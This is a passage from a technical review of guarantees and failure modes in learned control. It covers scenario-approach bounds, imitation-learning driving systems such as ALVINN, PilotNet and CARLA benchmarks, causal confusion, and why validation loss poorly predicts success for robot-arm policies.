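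For 1,000 scenarios and β of one in a million, the bound is 3.9% if three scenarios determine the design, 5.4% if six do and 7.7% if eleven do. This bound is looser than the convex one because it is more general. With five such scenarios it is about 5.0%, while the convex formula with d = 5 gives about 2.3% at the same confidence.

Campi and colleagues tested the method on a system whose matrix A varies at random. The task was to choose eight successive inputs in advance, without feedback, to bring a two-number state close to zero. Each input had to be a whole number from −5 to 5. A plan calculated for the average matrix scattered the final states widely. The plan calculated from 1,000 sampled matrices brought both numbers within 0.026 of zero in every sample, and three of the samples determined it. The failure rate for new matrices is therefore at most 3.9%. Before the calculation, the best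 available upper limit on the number of determining samples was 511, far too many for a useful guarantee. In 100 repetitions with new samples, the number of determining samples was always between three and seven, and the guarantee was correct every time.

### Certifying a property after the design

Engineers often become interested in a property they did not impose during design. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) show that the scenarios used for the design can also certify such a property. They count the scenarios that determined the design, add those in which the finished design lacks the new property, and calculate the bound from the total.

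Their example is a linear controller for an aircraft's sideways motion, with seven uncertain aerodynamic coefficients and 2,000 sampled aircraft. The controller kept a measure of deviation and effort below 12.04 for all of them. Four scenarios determined the design, so the probability that a new aircraft violates the design condition is at most 1.53%, with a one in ten million chance that this statement is wrong. (The 1.53% comes from a sharper version of ε(k). The formula above would give 2.5%.)

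Carè and colleagues considered a cost of 12.04 rather high and asked how often the cost would stay below 9.63, which is 80% of that value. In 71 of the 2,000 scenarios, the controller failed a condition that ensures a cost below 9.63. The total of 75 gives a bound of 6.94%, so at least 93% of new aircraft should stay below 9.63. The failure rate in the sample was 3.6%, and the bound is higher partly because the same aircraft were used to design and check the controller. An engineer can also design a controller for an easier substitute goal, then use the method to certify a goal that is too hard to optimise directly.

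Ordinary neural-network training fits this framework badly because it averages over all the training scenarios, so leaving out any one of them changes the final weights a little. Every scenario therefore counts as determining the design, k equals N, and the bound is 1. The count can be smaller if training changes the network only when it fails a scenario and continues until it fails none. Repeating such training on just the scenarios that caused a change would produce the same network, so only those count. But the network must then succeed in every training scenario, and none of the policies for the robot among the cylinders could do that if some fields have no way through. PAC-Bayes control allows such failures and includes them in the training cost.

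### Dependent scenarios and shifted environments

Every guarantee so far assumes that the scenarios are drawn independently from the distribution the policy will meet. The scenario proof relies on independence to multiply N − k chances of passing, and the PAC-Bayes bound relies on it to divide by N.

If the 1,000 recorded gusts came from only ten days, and all the gusts on each day were equally strong, the largest gust is the largest of ten independent values. The probability that more than 1% of future gusts exceed the margin is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, instead of the 0.004% that the formula gives for N = 1,000. Likewise, if 1,000 obstacle fields are 100 copies of each of ten fields, the correct N for PAC-Bayes is 10. With a divergence of 10, the square root rises from 0.10 to 0.91, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. An engineer with such data should count days or sites as scenarios,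 and either accept a weaker guarantee or collect data from more days or sites.

A shift from the training distribution D to a new distribution D′ requires a different method. Majumdar and colleagues limit the shift by assuming that KL(D′‖D) ≤ B. They first use the ordinary method to find an upper limit q on the expected cost under D. The upper limit under D′ is then the largest q′ for which kl(q′‖q) ≤ B.

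The obstacles in this test had radii from 0.1 to 1.1 metres. Small obstacles were more common in training, while all sizes were equally likely in the test, which raised the average radius by 11 centimetres. The divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed collision-free rate under this shift was 80.3%, and the estimated true rate was 91.8%. Policies trained directly on the test distribution had a guaranteed rate of 89.0% and an estimated true rate of 92.1%, so the shift lowered the guarantee far more than it lowered actual performance.

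More data would close only part of this gap. The estimated collision rate under the training distribution was about 5.4%. Even if the engineer knew that rate exactly, a divergence of 0.0819 would still allow a rate of about 17%. The guarantee must cover every distribution within that distance, including one that concentrates on the fields where the robot fails.

The value of B must come from outside the training data. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they wrote both obstacle generators. For a real forest or warehouse, an engineer would have to guess it, and for some changes no finite value is large enough. For example, if the new site contains obstacles 1.2 metres in radius and the training distribution never produces any larger than 1.1 metres, the divergence is infinite and the method gives no guarantee, even if the training and new environments look similar.

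## Steering a car by imitating human drivers

The robot among the cylinders steered using 20 distance readings, but a car that steers by camera uses tens of thousands of pixel values, and nobody can write a formula that converts those into a steering angle. Engineers instead train the policy to imitate recorded human driving, and must then deal with the policy drifting into positions that the recordings do not cover.

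### Teaching recovery with shifted images

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It had 960 inputs for a 30 × 32 pixel image, five hidden units and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, with only about 5,000 weights in total. The first version, which Pomerleau (1988) described in *ALVINN*, learned from simulated roads. Pomerleau later reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network handled sharp bends poorly if the simulated roads curved less than the test road.

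Pomerleau then trained the network on real images while a person drove the van, which caused two new problems. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the training images included no examples of steering back to it. On a long straight stretch, training on hundreds of similar images also erased what the network had learned about curves.

To solve the first problem, software made 14 altered copies of each camera image, in which the van appeared up to 1.75 metres further left or right, and adjusted the steering direction to match. To solve the second, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 images. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten images for which the network already predicted the steering best and five chosen at random, so that images of straight road could not displace those of curves. After five minutes of training at about 4 miles per hour, the network could also drive on parts of the road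 it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour.

NVIDIA's PilotNet applied the same idea with 250,000 weights and 72 hours of driving. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe the procedure:

1. Three cameras behind the windscreen film the road while a computer records the driver's steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Driving straight gives 0.
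2. The engineers keep only the images in which the driver stays in a lane, and include a higher proportion of curves.
3. The side cameras show what the centre camera would see if the car were off-centre. Software creates other shifts and rotations by redrawing the nearest camera's image as if everything below the horizon were flat ground.
4. Each altered image gets a new label, the steering command that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds.
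5. The network learns to predict these commands. In use, it receives only the centre camera's image.

Suppose the car is travelling straight at 10 metres per second, and the software shifts the view half a metre to the right. The car could return by curving left for one second and then right for one second, both with a radius of 200 metres. The label for the shifted image is then a left turn with 1/r = 0.005, although the driver was steering straight. With DAgger, an expert would provide this label, but here it can be calculated from the geometry without anyone driving the car to that position.

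The trick works only for small sideways shifts and rotations. It distorts anything that stands up from the ground, such as cars and trees, and it cannot show how another driver would react.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as Bojarski and colleagues assumed in their simulations, the driver took over about once every five minutes.

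### Does steering error predict driving?

Testing a network on recorded drives is much cheaper than letting it drive. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, checked whether results on recordings predict how well a network drives. They trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, varying the data, the architecture and the training method. They compared each network's steering error on recordings with its success in reaching destinations in a new town.

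| Error measure | Recordings used | Correlation with success (sign ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Centre camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Centre camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Centre camera | 0.61 |
| Errors in choosing left, straight or right | Centre camera | 0.65 |

These figures cover the half of the networks with the lowest errors. A correlation of 0.39 means the usual measure accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success. Adding images from the side cameras raises this to about 59%, because they test what the network would do away from the expert's path.

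Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A mistake at a junction lasts only a few frames, so it hardly affects the average error over hours of driving.

Choosing the network with the lowest squared error can therefore mean choosing a much worse driver. When Codevilla and colleagues trained a network to minimise absolute error instead of squared error, its squared error in the training town rose from 0.0010 to 0.0012, but its success rate rose from 84% to 96% there and from 20% to 52% in the new town. The network with the lowest squared error drove best in only six of 12 such comparisons.

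### The NoCrash benchmark

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues tested driving directly in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes in each of two CARLA towns, with no, regular or dense traffic. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision, even if it runs a red light.

The expert here was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so the demonstrations were more consistent than a human's. All of them came from the first town, which has 2.9 km of road, in four kinds of weather. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and it controlled the throttle and brake as well as the steering. After training on 10 hours of driving, it had these success rates:

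| Test conditions | No traffic | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, known weather | 97% | 83% | 42% |
| Training town, new weather | 96% | 77% | 47% |
| New town, known weather | 66% | 49% | 23% |
| New town, new weather | 90% | 56% | 24% |

In dense traffic, the network failed in 58% of runs in its own training town and weather. Its success rate fell by a further 18 points in the new town and weather, so the change of conditions accounted for fewer of its failures than its poor driving under the training conditions.

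On empty roads, the network's success rate fell by 7 points when both the town and the weather were new, but by 31 points when only the town was new. Codevilla and colleagues cite the smaller drop to conclude that traffic is much harder for the network than new surroundings. Their paper does not explain why the network did worse in the new town when the weather was familiar, which other researchers had also found.

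The routes themselves are not too hard. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning drove them almost perfectly, although its best version worked from a compact description of the scene.

### Ten times the data, worse driving

Codevilla and colleagues also trained their network on 2, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations. In most conditions, including dense traffic and new towns, 10 hours gave the best results. The paper's appendix compares why the networks trained on 10 and 100 hours failed.

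| Test conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Out of time, 10 h | Out of time, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather, no traffic | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Training town and weather, regular traffic | 83% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
| New town and weather, no traffic | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 57% | 43% | 6% | 28% |

With the extra 90 hours, collisions in regular traffic in the new town and weather fell from 37% of runs to 29%. The success rate still fell, because the car ran out of time far more often.

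The results at traffic lights were similar. On empty roads in the training conditions, the 100-hour network ran 27% of red lights and the 10-hour network ran 47%. In the new town and weather, the 100-hour network ran 78% and the 10-hour network ran 64%.

Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on data that lacks diversity. At an average speed of 20 km/h, 100 hours of driving would cover the town's 2.9 km of road almost 700 times, so most of the extra images show familiar places. The network also reacted better to the vehicle models and colours that were common in the demonstrations. The result resembles harmful overfitting, since performance held up in the training conditions and got worse in new ones, but it is not quite the same because the two networks trained on different amounts of data.

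One weakness of the finding is that it depends on how training starts. These networks began with weights already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Among networks that started from random weights, those trained on 100 hours of data had the highest success rates overall, though they still did worse than the best pre-trained networks with less data.

Second, a network's success depends heavily on its random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times, changing only the seed, and report a variation in success of 38% in dense traffic with pre-training and 42% without. On empty roads, pre-training cut the variation from 23% to 4%. Of two networks that differed only in the seed, one was prone to hitting the car in front and the other kept stopping for no reason. Comparing one network trained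 on 10 hours of driving with one trained on 100 hours could therefore mislead. The averages over four seeds still favour 10 hours in most conditions, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Cars that stay stopped

Many of the timeouts come from what Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. If a camera takes ten images a second and the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light, the recording contains 300 images of a stopped car, and the expert presses the throttle only in the last. The rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right in 299 of the 300 cases. A policy that follows this rule has a very low prediction error, but once the car stops, it never starts moving again. Cowling's robot arms that never left their rest position failed in a similar way.

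The share of runs that failed like this grew with the amount of training data. To reduce these failures, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to use visual cues for how fast the car should go, such as free space ahead, and to rely less on the speedometer. In the new town and weather, adding this task raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

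The inertia problem is one example of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recorded braking well, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing prompts the network to start braking.

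Past observations can also make a policy drive worse, because it can infer the previous action from them. If the expert changes the steering command in 5 frames out of 100, a policy that repeats the last command is right 95% of the time. When the policy drives, it repeats its own last command, so a car that starts out straight keeps going straight at the first bend. Validation on held-out recordings cannot reveal the problem, because repeating the expert's last command works just as well there.

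de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, the policies that could see it had a lower validation loss but scored worse. They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better but drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4 without the history. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is the clearer evidence.

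"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes training one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset drives best. The second step requires either trial runs or an expert who answers questions, because recordings alone generally cannot show which inputs caused the expert's actions. With an expert available, the method needed far fewer questions than DAgger.

Engineers still have no general fix for this family of problems, which *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls a standing hazard of imitation learning. Unless an expert was available to correct the policy as it ran, each instance has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another. Some developers leave out the input that a policy might rely on too heavily. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann,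 Gu and colleagues (2025) trained driving networks at NVIDIA without the car's past path, because it can predict the future path too well.

### A car that pulls to one side

A policy can also fail because the car has changed, even on a familiar road. In *Robust Neural Network for Sim-to-Real Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Pareigis and Maaß trained PilotNet in CARLA on a car with perfect steering, then made the test car steer 7.5 degrees further left than commanded. They studied this because a miniature car's steering can shift whenever someone picks the car up.

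PilotNet computes an absolute steering angle from a single image. To drive the altered car straight, it must command 7.5 degrees to the right, but it only does so when the image shows the car too far left. If it corrects by 7.5 degrees per metre of displacement, the car settles a metre to the left of its proper path. The test result was similar. PilotNet drove on or near the line in the middle of the road and behaved erratically in curves, where it could leave its lane, but it reached the end of the test route.

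Pareigis and Maaß's alternative, PilotNet Delta, takes the last three images as input and predicts how much the steering angle should change. While the car is too far left, the network keeps adding to the angle. Because of this behaviour, which control engineers call integral action, a constant offset cannot hold the car off-centre.

| Network | Mean error, normal steering | Mean error, 7.5° offset | Largest error, 7.5° offset |
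|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | 0.11 m | 0.98 m | 1.46 m |
| PilotNet Delta | 0.55 m | 0.57 m | 1.19 m |

PilotNet Delta is robust to the steering offset but five times less accurate than PilotNet when the steering is normal. If PilotNet's error grows in proportion to the offset, PilotNet Delta is better only for offsets above about 4 degrees. Pareigis and Maaß had trouble training PilotNet Delta because the data contained few large changes in steering angle from one image to the next. They tested both networks on one simple simulated route and had not yet tried them on a real model car.

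### Scaling up the recordings

Companies now have far more varied driving data than the 2019 experiments used. Naumann and colleagues used between 16 and 8,192 hours of real driving from more than ten countries, and trained and tested their networks on separate regions. The networks predicted the car's path over the next three seconds from a camera image, the car's current motion and the next manoeuvre.

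The error on recorded drives kept falling as the training data increased, but more and more slowly. The smaller network would need an estimated 4,000 more hours of data to improve by a further 1%, and 273,000 to improve by 5%. A larger network matched the smaller one's error with 63% less data.

Driving improved much less than prediction. In two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic, the average distance the car travelled before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 km after 256 hours of training data. Neither larger planning layers nor altering the training images to resemble the simulator's helped. The other 97% of the data therefore improved the predictions but not the driving, although two scenarios are a narrow test and the networks had trained only on real images.

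Waymo obtained a more encouraging result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models receive the positions and movements of nearby road users, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights, rather than camera images, and predict how everyone will move. Waymo then adapted the models to drive in 30-second simulations, where some of the other road users could react.

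As Waymo's researchers increased the computing power used for training, both the prediction error and the number of failed simulations fell. They suggest that earlier studies found a weaker link between the two because those studies compared models with different architectures and training objectives, whereas Waymo changed only the scale of one design. This explanation fits the 2018 results, in which the networks differed in many ways at once, but it doesn't explain NVIDIA's plateau, since NVIDIA's networks also shared a design.

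The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two studies differ in so many other respects. Waymo had over 50 times as much data and enlarged its models along with it. Its models also didn't have to interpret images, and at every step they generated 128 possible paths and chose one close to the rest. The definition of failure matters too, because Waymo's partly measures imitation. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so a car that drove safely but much faster than the human would fail.

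The 2019 warning about repetitive data still applies. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. In NVIDIA's data, 92% of the driving was lane keeping, and Baniodeh and colleagues note that their recordings are mostly of uneventful driving.

### Training inside a learned simulator

Another way to close the gap between prediction and driving is to let the policy drive during training. The company comma.ai does this with simulators made from recorded drives, as Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. A world model is a network that generates the next camera image from past images and the car's movement. Training works as follows:

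1. The simulation starts from a short piece of a real recording.
2. The policy chooses an action, and a model of the car calculates where this takes it. The car model includes effects such as wind and delayed steering, and varies them so that the policy learns to cope with different cars.
3. The world model generates the image that the camera would record from the new position.
4. A planning model, which also receives a later part of the recording, works out a path from the car's current position to where the human driver ended up.
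5. The policy learns to take the first action on that path without seeing the later part of the recording.

This resembles DAgger, except that the planning model replaces the human expert. It also serves the same purpose as PilotNet's shifted images, but the policy's own mistakes determine which positions the policy learns from.

Goff and colleagues compared this policy with an ordinary cloned policy and with one trained in a simpler simulator. That simulator uses estimated distances to redraw recorded images from new positions, much as PilotNet's software did by assuming flat ground. They tested all three policies in a separate simulator, where the car started slightly out of position.

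| Training method | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from recordings | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The cloned policy had the lowest error on recorded drives but drove by far the worst. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found only a weak link between this error and how well a policy drives. The link therefore remains weak when developers compare different training methods, even if it is stronger within a single design like Waymo's.

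The policy also showed a new form of causal confusion. Redrawn images contain visible flaws that grow with the car's distance from the recorded path, and the policy learned to use these flaws to work out the right correction. Goff and colleagues limited this by adding noise that restricts how much information the image-processing part of the network can pass on. The simpler simulator also can't move the car more than about 4 metres from the recorded path without serious distortion, and other drivers in it never react. The world model avoids these restrictions, but when the researchers moved the simulated car half a metre sideways, the generated images showed a smaller shift.

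Both policies trained in simulators have steered real cars through openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system. Over about two months, 500 users had the system switched on for 48% of the distance they drove with the redrawn-image policy and 52% with the world-model policy. These figures show people were willing to use the system, but they don't measure its safety. A conventional controller handled the speed, so the trial could not show whether the inertia problem was solved.

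Other developers are extending the approach. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot to closed-loop driving in neural reconstructions of scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a system that learns to drive, then improves by reinforcement learning inside a world model.

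## Robot arms trained from demonstrations: overfitting that improves performance

Cloned driving policies with the lowest error on recordings sometimes drive the worst. In experiments with robot arms, a network's validation loss can even rise as training continues while the arm gets better at its task.

Researchers have known about this mismatch since at least 2021. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks. According to Cowling, they found that the saved network with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one. Barannikov (2024), in *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?*, reported that practitioners still had no agreed way to choose a network with validation data. In Barannikov's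 simulated experiment, one type of policy improved while its validation loss rose, and the success rate of another rose by more than 15% while its loss hardly changed.

### Action chunks and flow matching

Many recent policies for robot arms combine two techniques. One is action chunking, in which the policy observes once and outputs the next k actions together. The robot usually carries out all k actions before the policy observes again. At 50 actions a second, a chunk of 25 actions lasts half a second.

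Flow matching lets a policy choose between several good motions. Suppose half of the demonstrators move the gripper round a cup 10 cm to the left, and the other half go 10 cm to the right. A network that minimises squared error outputs the average of the two and hits the cup. A flow-matching network instead starts from random numbers and turns them, in small steps, into one motion or the other. For an action with a single number, training works as follows:

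1. Take a recorded action a and a random number z.
2. Mix them into x = (1 − t)z + ta, where t is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Give the network the observation, x and t. It predicts a − z, the direction from the random number to the action.
4. Use the squared error of this prediction as the loss.

To choose an action, the policy starts with x = z at t = 0 and repeatedly moves x a little in the predicted direction. The value of x at t = 1 is the action. When the policy predicts a chunk, the symbols a, x and z stand for long lists of numbers instead of single numbers. Diffusion policies are closely related. Their networks learn to predict the noise in a corrupted action chunk, which the policy then removes step by step.

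### Success after the validation minimum

Overfitting is hard to study with human demonstrations because they are expensive and researchers cannot vary one property at a time. Park and Levine therefore built OCBench, a set of 28 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as stacking blocks, locking a drawer and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A program generates the demonstrations, imitating three properties that Park and Levine attribute to human demonstrators: people keep to a narrow range of motions, follow a plan they made earlier, and use different strategies on different occasions. For each demonstration, the program picks random waypoints, grasps and speeds and joins them into a smooth motion. It occasionally makes a mistake and recovers. It can produce up to 200,000 steps a second on one graphics processor.

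They trained flow-matching policies on 30,000 demonstrations of a task with two blocks, and on 10,000 demonstrations of a task with a block, a drawer and a window. In both tasks, the validation loss reached a minimum and then kept rising, which indicates overfitting, but the success rate generally did not fall. It was substantially higher at the end of training than at the validation minimum. Every test run had a new random layout, so the policies were succeeding on scenarios they had not seen in training.

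Park and Levine also found that more data can make a policy slightly worse. This goes against the usual expectation, described in the Stanford AI Lab's summary of the 2021 study, that larger datasets are likely to train better robots because they cover more situations. In OCBench, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did better than those trained on 50,000 in a one-block task, and better than those trained on 30,000 in the drawer task. The differences were statistically significant, and a single lucky sample is unlikely to explain them because each result is an average over four independently drawn datasets.

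*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* also found that driving networks did worse with more data, and attributed this to repetitive recordings. Repetition cannot be the reason in OCBench, where the small and large datasets come from the same distribution.

Collecting more demonstrations can still help when engineers have only a few. On Cowling's real robot arm, one type of policy succeeded in 1 of 40 runs after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100.

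### Does the loss measure the wrong thing?

Park and Levine consider three explanations for why overfitting might be harmless or even useful. One is that the flow-matching loss is a poor measure of the actions a policy produces.

The loss can rise while the actions stay just as good. Suppose demonstrators in nearly identical situations choose actions that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. One network has learned the whole curve and outputs a random draw from it. Another has memorised the one action, a₁, that it saw in training. If the held-out recording contains a different draw, a₂, both networks' actions have the same average squared error, 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

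The two networks have very different losses. The memorising network steers every x towards a₁, so it predicts the direction (a₁ − x)/(1 − t). The correct direction is (a₂ − x)/(1 − t), so the squared error is (a₁ − a₂)²/(1 − t)², which becomes very large as t approaches 1. The other network avoids this error because it infers the target action from x, which by then consists mostly of a₂.

| t | Average loss, whole curve learned | Average loss, one action memorised |
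|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 200 |

Real networks memorise less perfectly, so their losses rise less. As the example shows, memorising can be harmless for robot arms because a demonstrator's old choice may still be a good one. It doubled the control cost for the car in the wind because old gusts will not recur.

Experiments on real robots support this explanation. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a two-armed robot on 7,000 hours of human demonstrations. They tested each policy 50 times on each of three tasks: throwing bottles into a bin, loading plates into a rack and turning mugs the right way up. Policies with a lower training loss succeeded more often, as did policies with a lower validation action error, which compares the finished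 actions with the recorded ones. Validation loss had no significant relation to success. For one type of policy, this loss fell and then rose while the robot kept improving.

Action error can also be misleading. Allshire and colleagues note that running a diffusion policy with fewer steps lowers its action error without improving the robot's performance. This is probably because fewer steps bring the output closer to the average of the possible motions. In the cup example, the average has a squared error of 100 cm² whichever side the demonstrator chose. A policy that picks a side at random never hits the cup, but its squared error is 0 half the time and 400 cm² the other half, or 200 cm² on average.

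In OCBench, action error also tracked success better than the flow-matching loss did. However, success kept rising after 200,000 training steps, when action error had levelled off, and action error did not fully explain the advantage of the smaller datasets.

### Is the network too small?

A network with too few parameters might fit 10,000 demonstrations well but not 50,000. To test this, Park and Levine trained networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters. Networks trained on the smaller datasets still performed better, although each setting in this test had only two training runs.

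Network size does affect success in general. On two OCBench tasks, success kept improving up to about half a billion parameters, even though the policies received exact object positions instead of images. Much smaller networks were enough for older benchmarks, where the programs that generated the demonstrations varied the motions mainly by adding random noise.

The policies trained on more data may simply have needed more training, and the results with larger networks do not rule this out. With the same number of training steps, each demonstration in a set of 10,000 is used five times as often as each one in a set of 50,000. Cowling found that larger datasets take longer to learn. Training one diffusion policy ten times as long reduced its action error on held-out demonstrations by 2% with 12 training demonstrations and by 29% with 200.

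### Does the robot follow the nearest recorded motion?

Park and Levine leave open the explanation that a closely fitted policy follows the most similar motion in its training data. Even if this motion did not suit the new layout exactly, it would keep the arm near situations covered in training, so small errors would be less likely to compound.

The best evidence that policies behave like this comes from He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*. They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using one demonstration at each of 30 positions. They then compared the policy's motions with the recorded ones using the score

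similarity = 1 − (distance to the nearest recorded motion)/(distance between the two nearest recorded motions)

A score of 1 means the policy replays a recording exactly, and 0.5 means it moves halfway between two recordings. At the training positions, the scores were close to 1. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring motions instead of blending them. It even replayed a recorded motion when the researchers replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog.

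He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table, which finds the training observation most similar to the current one and replays the actions recorded there. Like the diffusion policy, it succeeded in every trial at the training positions, but it ran about 300 times faster and used less than 1% of the memory. A simpler table that compared images pixel by pixel succeeded in only 63% of trials. A lookup table's success therefore depends on how it measures similarity, which is the part a network has to learn.

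Replaying a recorded motion works if the gripper can tolerate the difference between the old position and the new one. If the recorded cups stand in a row 4 cm apart, a new cup in that row is at most 2 cm from a recorded one, and a wide gripper may still close round it. The same policy would fail at inserting a key, which requires far more precision.

The lookup-table explanation has two gaps. First, He and colleagues tested only small datasets, and they expect that policies might learn to generalise their actions with much more data. The smallest dataset in the OCBench comparison has 10,000 demonstrations. Second, a lookup table should work better with 50,000 demonstrations than with 10,000, because the nearest demonstration is then usually closer. Following the nearest motion can therefore explain why overfitting is harmless, but not by itself why a smaller dataset would be better.

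Another experiment by Park and Levine offers indirect support. They gave policies the same information in four forms that differed only in the scale of the numbers; in one, for example, all positions were multiplied by 10. The policies trained on a constant supply of new demonstrations. Their training and validation errors were almost identical, but their success rates differed substantially.

To find out why, the researchers measured each policy's error in the states it actually reached. In a Tower of Hanoi task, they had the demonstration program make a new plan from each of these states and compared its action with the policy's. This test-time error tracked success better than the validation error did, but it still counts a good action as wrong if the program chooses a different one.

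The experiment shows that policies with equal validation errors can behave differently in situations the recorded demonstrations don't cover. It does not show that overfitting improves behaviour in those situations, because policies that continually train on new data have no fixed dataset to overfit. A direct test would measure one policy's test-time error as its validation loss rises.

### Why chunks work better than single actions

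Policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on two OCBench tasks, even with unlimited new demonstrations, while policies that chose 25 at a time did far better. This seems odd at first, because policies that choose one action at a time observe more often and so have more information.

One possible reason is that choosing actions less often leaves fewer chances for errors to build up. Another is that a chunk preserves the demonstrator's plan. A policy that decides at every step which side of the cup to pass may switch between left and right until it hits the cup, while a chunk commits it to one side for half a second.

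*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) used a delayed policy to separate the two reasons. This policy chooses a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. Errors have as many chances to build up as in an ordinary single-action policy, yet the delayed policy matched action chunking on human demonstrations. In OCBench, Park and Levine found that a policy with a random delay of zero to nine steps also did well, though not as well as one that used action chunking.

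They also changed the demonstrations so that the program made a new random plan at every step, which left no long-term plan for a chunk to preserve. The advantage of chunks shrank but did not disappear, so both reasons seem to contribute.

In OCBench, showing the policy its past states could reduce success, although it might seem a better way to preserve the plan and it lowered both the loss and the action error. The policies may have learned to repeat their previous action, as in the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues describe. Overfitting cannot explain the drop in success, because these policies also trained on a constant supply of new demonstrations.

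### 930 runs on a real arm

Cowling tested how well validation measures predict success on a real, low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study compared four types of policy. ACT predicts a chunk of actions directly, Diffusion Policy uses diffusion, and SmolVLA and π₀.₅ use flow matching and start from pretrained networks. Each trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, with another 25 held out. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on the full recordings and also on trimmed ones, which begin when the demonstrator first moves. The 82 trained networks made 930 runs in total.

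The table below gives the rank correlation between action error on the held-out demonstrations and success on the robot. A value of −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success.

| Policy | Correlation, all networks | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation, same training demonstrations | Runs in which the arm never moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
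| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| π₀.₅ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

Within each type, networks with a lower error tended to succeed more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among networks trained on the same demonstrations, the error had no significant relation to success. This last finding is weak evidence because most networks made only ten runs, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points.

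Across policy types trained with 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success rate. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

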